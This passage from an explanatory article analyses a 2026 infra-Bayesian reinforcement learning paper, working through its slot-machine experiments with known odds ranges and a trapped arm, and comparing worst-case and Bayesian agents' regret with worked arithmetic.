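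Matolcsi suspected that the laws would also have to be impossibly detailed, so no agent could fully adopt either theory. He thought infra-Bayesianism needs less detail but makes agents more paranoid than necessary. He guessed that only the basic Bayesian idea, that agents roughly update on evidence, would help anyone understand how an AI thinks.

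## A simulated choice between a safe arm and a trapped arm

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Twelve participants in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, wrote the paper with their mentor, Paul Rapoport. Their slot machine experiments, unlike their run of Newcomb's problem, involve a worst case, and they give a first measure of what an agent gains and loses by expecting the worst.

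### How the program stores beliefs

The program, which stores only the corners of each infradistribution, builds every belief from three components:

- A single a-measure represents a hypothesis without Knightian uncertainty.
- A *classical mixture* combines several sets using prior weights. Each of its members is a weighted average of a-measures, one from each set.
- A *Knightian mixture* pools the a-measures from several sets and gives them no weights.

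Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.45, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.3 under the first and 0.6 under the second. A classical mixture with equal weights values the ticket at their average, 0.45, while a Knightian mixture values it at the lower of the two, 0.3.

The program can nest the two kinds of mixture, but classical mixtures can have many corners to check. Pooling ten sets with two corners each gives at most 20 corners, while averaging them, as a classical mixture does, can give up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

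For slot machines with independent arms and win-or-lose pulls, the program stores only the number of pulls and wins for each arm, because the order of the pulls doesn't matter. On every turn, it calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a list, follows the best one and updates its beliefs.

Aryal and colleagues first checked that the program reproduces ordinary Bayesian behaviour. They gave it a single a-measure containing the same grid of possible winning odds as a standard Bayesian agent, then ran both agents on four two-armed machines with the same random numbers and got identical results. This checks only the code, not the theory, because the update formula reduces to Bayes' rule in this case.

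### Two arms with known ranges

In the first experiment, arm 1 wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lower ends, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2.

Each Bayesian opponent had a *point-mass* prior, so it was certain of one exact pair of odds, taken from the ends of the two ranges. Arm 1 is better in only one of the four possible pairs, 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent certain of that pair always pulls arm 1. If the odds are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per pull compared with the better arm. Always pulling arm 2 loses at most 0.3 per pull, when the odds are 0.7 and 0.4.

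The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, but so do the Bayesians certain of any of the other three pairs. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose arm 2, since they would value the arms at 0.5 and 0.6. They argue that the ranges alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian should use, while the infra-Bayesian agent can work from the ranges directly. That is a fair point about where priors come from, but the experiment doesn't show that a reasonable Bayesian would do worse.

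The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 wins more often for thousands of pulls. Aryal and colleagues defend this because a hostile mechanism could be using arm 1 as bait. However, an agent can guard against bait and still benefit from a good arm. In the long run, Exp3, for example, would get close to the guaranteed 0.4 per pull, and more if arm 1 kept winning.

### The design of the trap experiment

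In the second experiment, the agents have to learn which of two arms wins with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. The world is also either safe or risky. In a safe world, a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0. In a risky world, the arm with the better odds is trapped. It still wins with probability 0.7, but it occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The other arm is the same in both worlds.

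After a catastrophe, the agent can change arms and keep collecting rewards, so the trapped arm is not a trap in the sense of an irreversible mistake.

Aryal and colleagues compared three agents:

- The *greedy Bayesian* gives the risky world a prior probability and always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward.
- The *Thompson sampler* has the same kind of prior but uses Thompson sampling, with a new random draw of a hypothesis on every turn.
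- The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm has the better odds, but a Knightian mixture for whether the world is safe or risky. It pulls the arm with the higher worst-case value.

In one set of runs, 99 percent of worlds were risky, and in another 1 percent were. Regret is the expected reward an agent gave up compared with one that knew the true world. The last column gives the regret that 95 percent of runs stayed at or below.

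| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 64.5% | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampler | 99% | 8.0% | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | Thompson sampler | 1% | 64.5% | 580.8 | 950.4 |
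| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson sampler | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 7.6 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's.

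### How many pulls the regrets represent

The paper doesn't give the length of each run or the trapped arm's chance of catastrophe, but the figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull. The trapped arm would then have an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the safe arm's 0.3. The median regret of 9.6 would correspond to one pull of the trapped arm, 624 to 65 pulls, and 960 to all 100. In a safe world, each pull of the 0.3 arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so 39.6 would correspond to 99 pulls and 40 to all 100.

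The 64.5 percent catastrophe rate in the table is also close to the expected rate, since an agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm has a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls.

The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior usually stops pulling the trapped arm before the run ends. A reward of −1,000 is impossible in a safe world, so after one catastrophe the agent is certain that the world is risky. Each pull has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so the first catastrophe comes within 69 pulls half the time, close to the experiment's median of 65. Aryal and colleagues call this prior misspecified, but it gives the true world a probability above zero. The experiment therefore tests a badly wrong prior rather than one that excludes the truth.

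Thompson sampling hardly helps with the wrong prior. At first it draws a risky world only about once in a hundred turns, and on the other turns it looks for the arm with the better odds. With the correct prior, its median result is worse than the greedy agent's, because it sometimes draws a hypothesis under which the trapped arm is safer and pulls that arm.

### Why wins make the cautious agent suspicious

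The two worlds differ only in that the risky one contains a trap, so the risky world is the infra-Bayesian agent's worst case for either arm. The agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that the world is risky, which is why its results in the first two rows of the table match the greedy Bayesian's.

Before the first pull, each arm is equally likely to be the trapped one, so both have a worst-case value of 0.5 × (−9.3) + 0.5 × 0.3 = −4.5. The agent picks one at random. If it wins, the chance that it pulled the trapped arm, which has the better odds, rises to 0.7. That arm's worst-case value drops to about −6.4 and the other's rises to about −2.6, so the agent switches. If the first pull pays nothing, the agent stays with the same arm.

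In a risky world, this reasoning quickly leads the agent to the harmless arm. In a safe world, it leads the agent to the worse arm, usually after a single pull of the better one. The agent then wins about 30 times in 100 pulls, when it could have won about 70. The arm it settles on gives the same rewards in both worlds, so pulling it gives the agent no evidence that the world is safe.

### Averages tell a different story from medians

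The medians leave out rare large losses. When only 1 percent of worlds are risky, the greedy Bayesian's median regret of 0.4 doesn't reflect the runs in which it meets a trap. We can estimate the averages from the design. Each pull has about a 70 percent chance of giving evidence that favors the arm with the better odds, so an agent pulls the arm it is trying to avoid about three times on average before it settles. The bold agent below is the greedy Bayesian with a 1 percent prior, and the cautious agent is the infra-Bayesian.

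| Agent | Average regret in a risky world | Average regret in a safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | about 600 | about 1 |
| Cautious | about 30 | about 39 |

If 1 percent of worlds are risky, the average regret over all worlds is about 7 for the bold agent and 39 for the cautious one. The bold agent still does better on average, but by a factor of five or six instead of a hundred. The two agents would have the same average regret if about 6 percent of worlds were risky.

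The comparison also depends on the length of the run. In a risky world with no time limit, the bold agent pulls the trapped arm about 100 times on average before its first catastrophe, then stops with a regret of about 960. In a safe world, the cautious agent keeps losing 0.4 on nearly every turn, so its regret passes 960 after about 2,400 turns. A very patient agent should therefore test the tempting arm. If it pulls that arm 500 times without a catastrophe, the world is almost certainly safe, since the chance of this in a risky world is about 0.7 percent. The regret from testing becomes negligible in a long enough run, so a learner can have low regret in both worlds.

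### A Bayesian with a less extreme prior

A Bayesian doesn't need to be nearly certain of danger to avoid the trap. If *r* is the probability of a risky world, the arm with the better odds has an expected reward of

0.7 − 10*r*,

while the other arm has 0.3. A greedy Bayesian therefore prefers the other arm whenever *r* is above 4 percent:

| Probability of a risky world | Expected reward of the tempting arm | Greedy choice |
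|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | tempting arm |
| 4% | 0.3 | either |
| 10% | −0.3 | other arm |
| 50% | −4.3 | other arm |
| 99% | −9.2 | other arm |

A Bayesian agent that considered the two worlds equally likely would thus have avoided the tempting arm. It might still have pulled that arm a few times by mistake, and each harmless pull would have slightly lowered the probability it assigned to a risky world. But that probability would fall below 4 percent only after more than 300 such pulls, and a run has only 100 pulls. This agent would have had about the same regret as the infra-Bayesian agent, including the large regret in safe worlds.

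The gap between 624 and 9.6 therefore comes from one particular prior, which gave only a 1 percent probability to something that was true 99 percent of the time. Worst-case choice protects against that mistake without requiring the designer to estimate how common risky worlds are. But the designer still has to know that such catastrophes are possible. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis contained only safe worlds would have pulled the trapped arm, just as the greedy Bayesian did.

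The designer also decides how cautious the agent is by choosing what to leave without probabilities. The program could, for example, give weight *w* to the hypothesis "safe or risky" and the rest to "safe". If the agent knew which arm had the better odds, that arm would have a value of 0.7 − 10*w* before any updating, and the agent would avoid it if *w* was above 4 percent. *w* would then have the same effect as the Bayesian's probability of a risky world and would be just as hard to choose.

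### Two ways to measure the same agent

Theorists usually compare an infra-Bayesian agent with the best guarantee under the true hypothesis, as Kosoy and Pathak do. This standard is more lenient than the one in the table.

In the trap experiment, suppose the true hypothesis specifies which arm has the better odds but not whether the world is safe or risky. The best guarantee is then 0.3 per pull, or 30 over a 100-pull run. In a safe world, an agent that pulls the better arm once and the worse arm 99 times expects to earn 0.7 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.4. Its regret is −0.4 relative to the guarantee, but 39.6 in the table.

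Both figures are correct. The first measures whether the agent secured what its hypothesis guarantees, and the second measures what it missed because the hypothesis left out whether the world was safe. To do well by the second measure too, the infra-Bayesian agent would need "safe" as a separate hypothesis on which it also had to achieve low regret, so it would have to experiment with the tempting arm. The simulated agent is greedy and never chooses an arm in order to learn.

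### From slot machines to larger problems

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret still grows linearly with the number of pulls, as it does in both experiments. In the trap experiment, the cautious agent's regret of 39.6 over 100 pulls in a safe world would grow to nearly 4,000 over 10,000 pulls. In the experiment with known ranges, regret can be as high as 0.3 on every pull.

The program handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. The agent's actions can't change what it faces on the next turn, except for the predictor's response in Newcomb-like problems. Aryal and colleagues leave open how to extend the program to continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation. Function approximation, for example with a neural network, would let the agent generalise to situations it hasn't met. They also want the agent to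 plan over several steps, and say that some of this work is already under way.

The theory's guarantees cover more problems than its efficient algorithms do. Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for problems with many states, but Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm handles only one family of one-state problems. Kosoy and Pathak suggest trying to extend their techniques to problems with many states.
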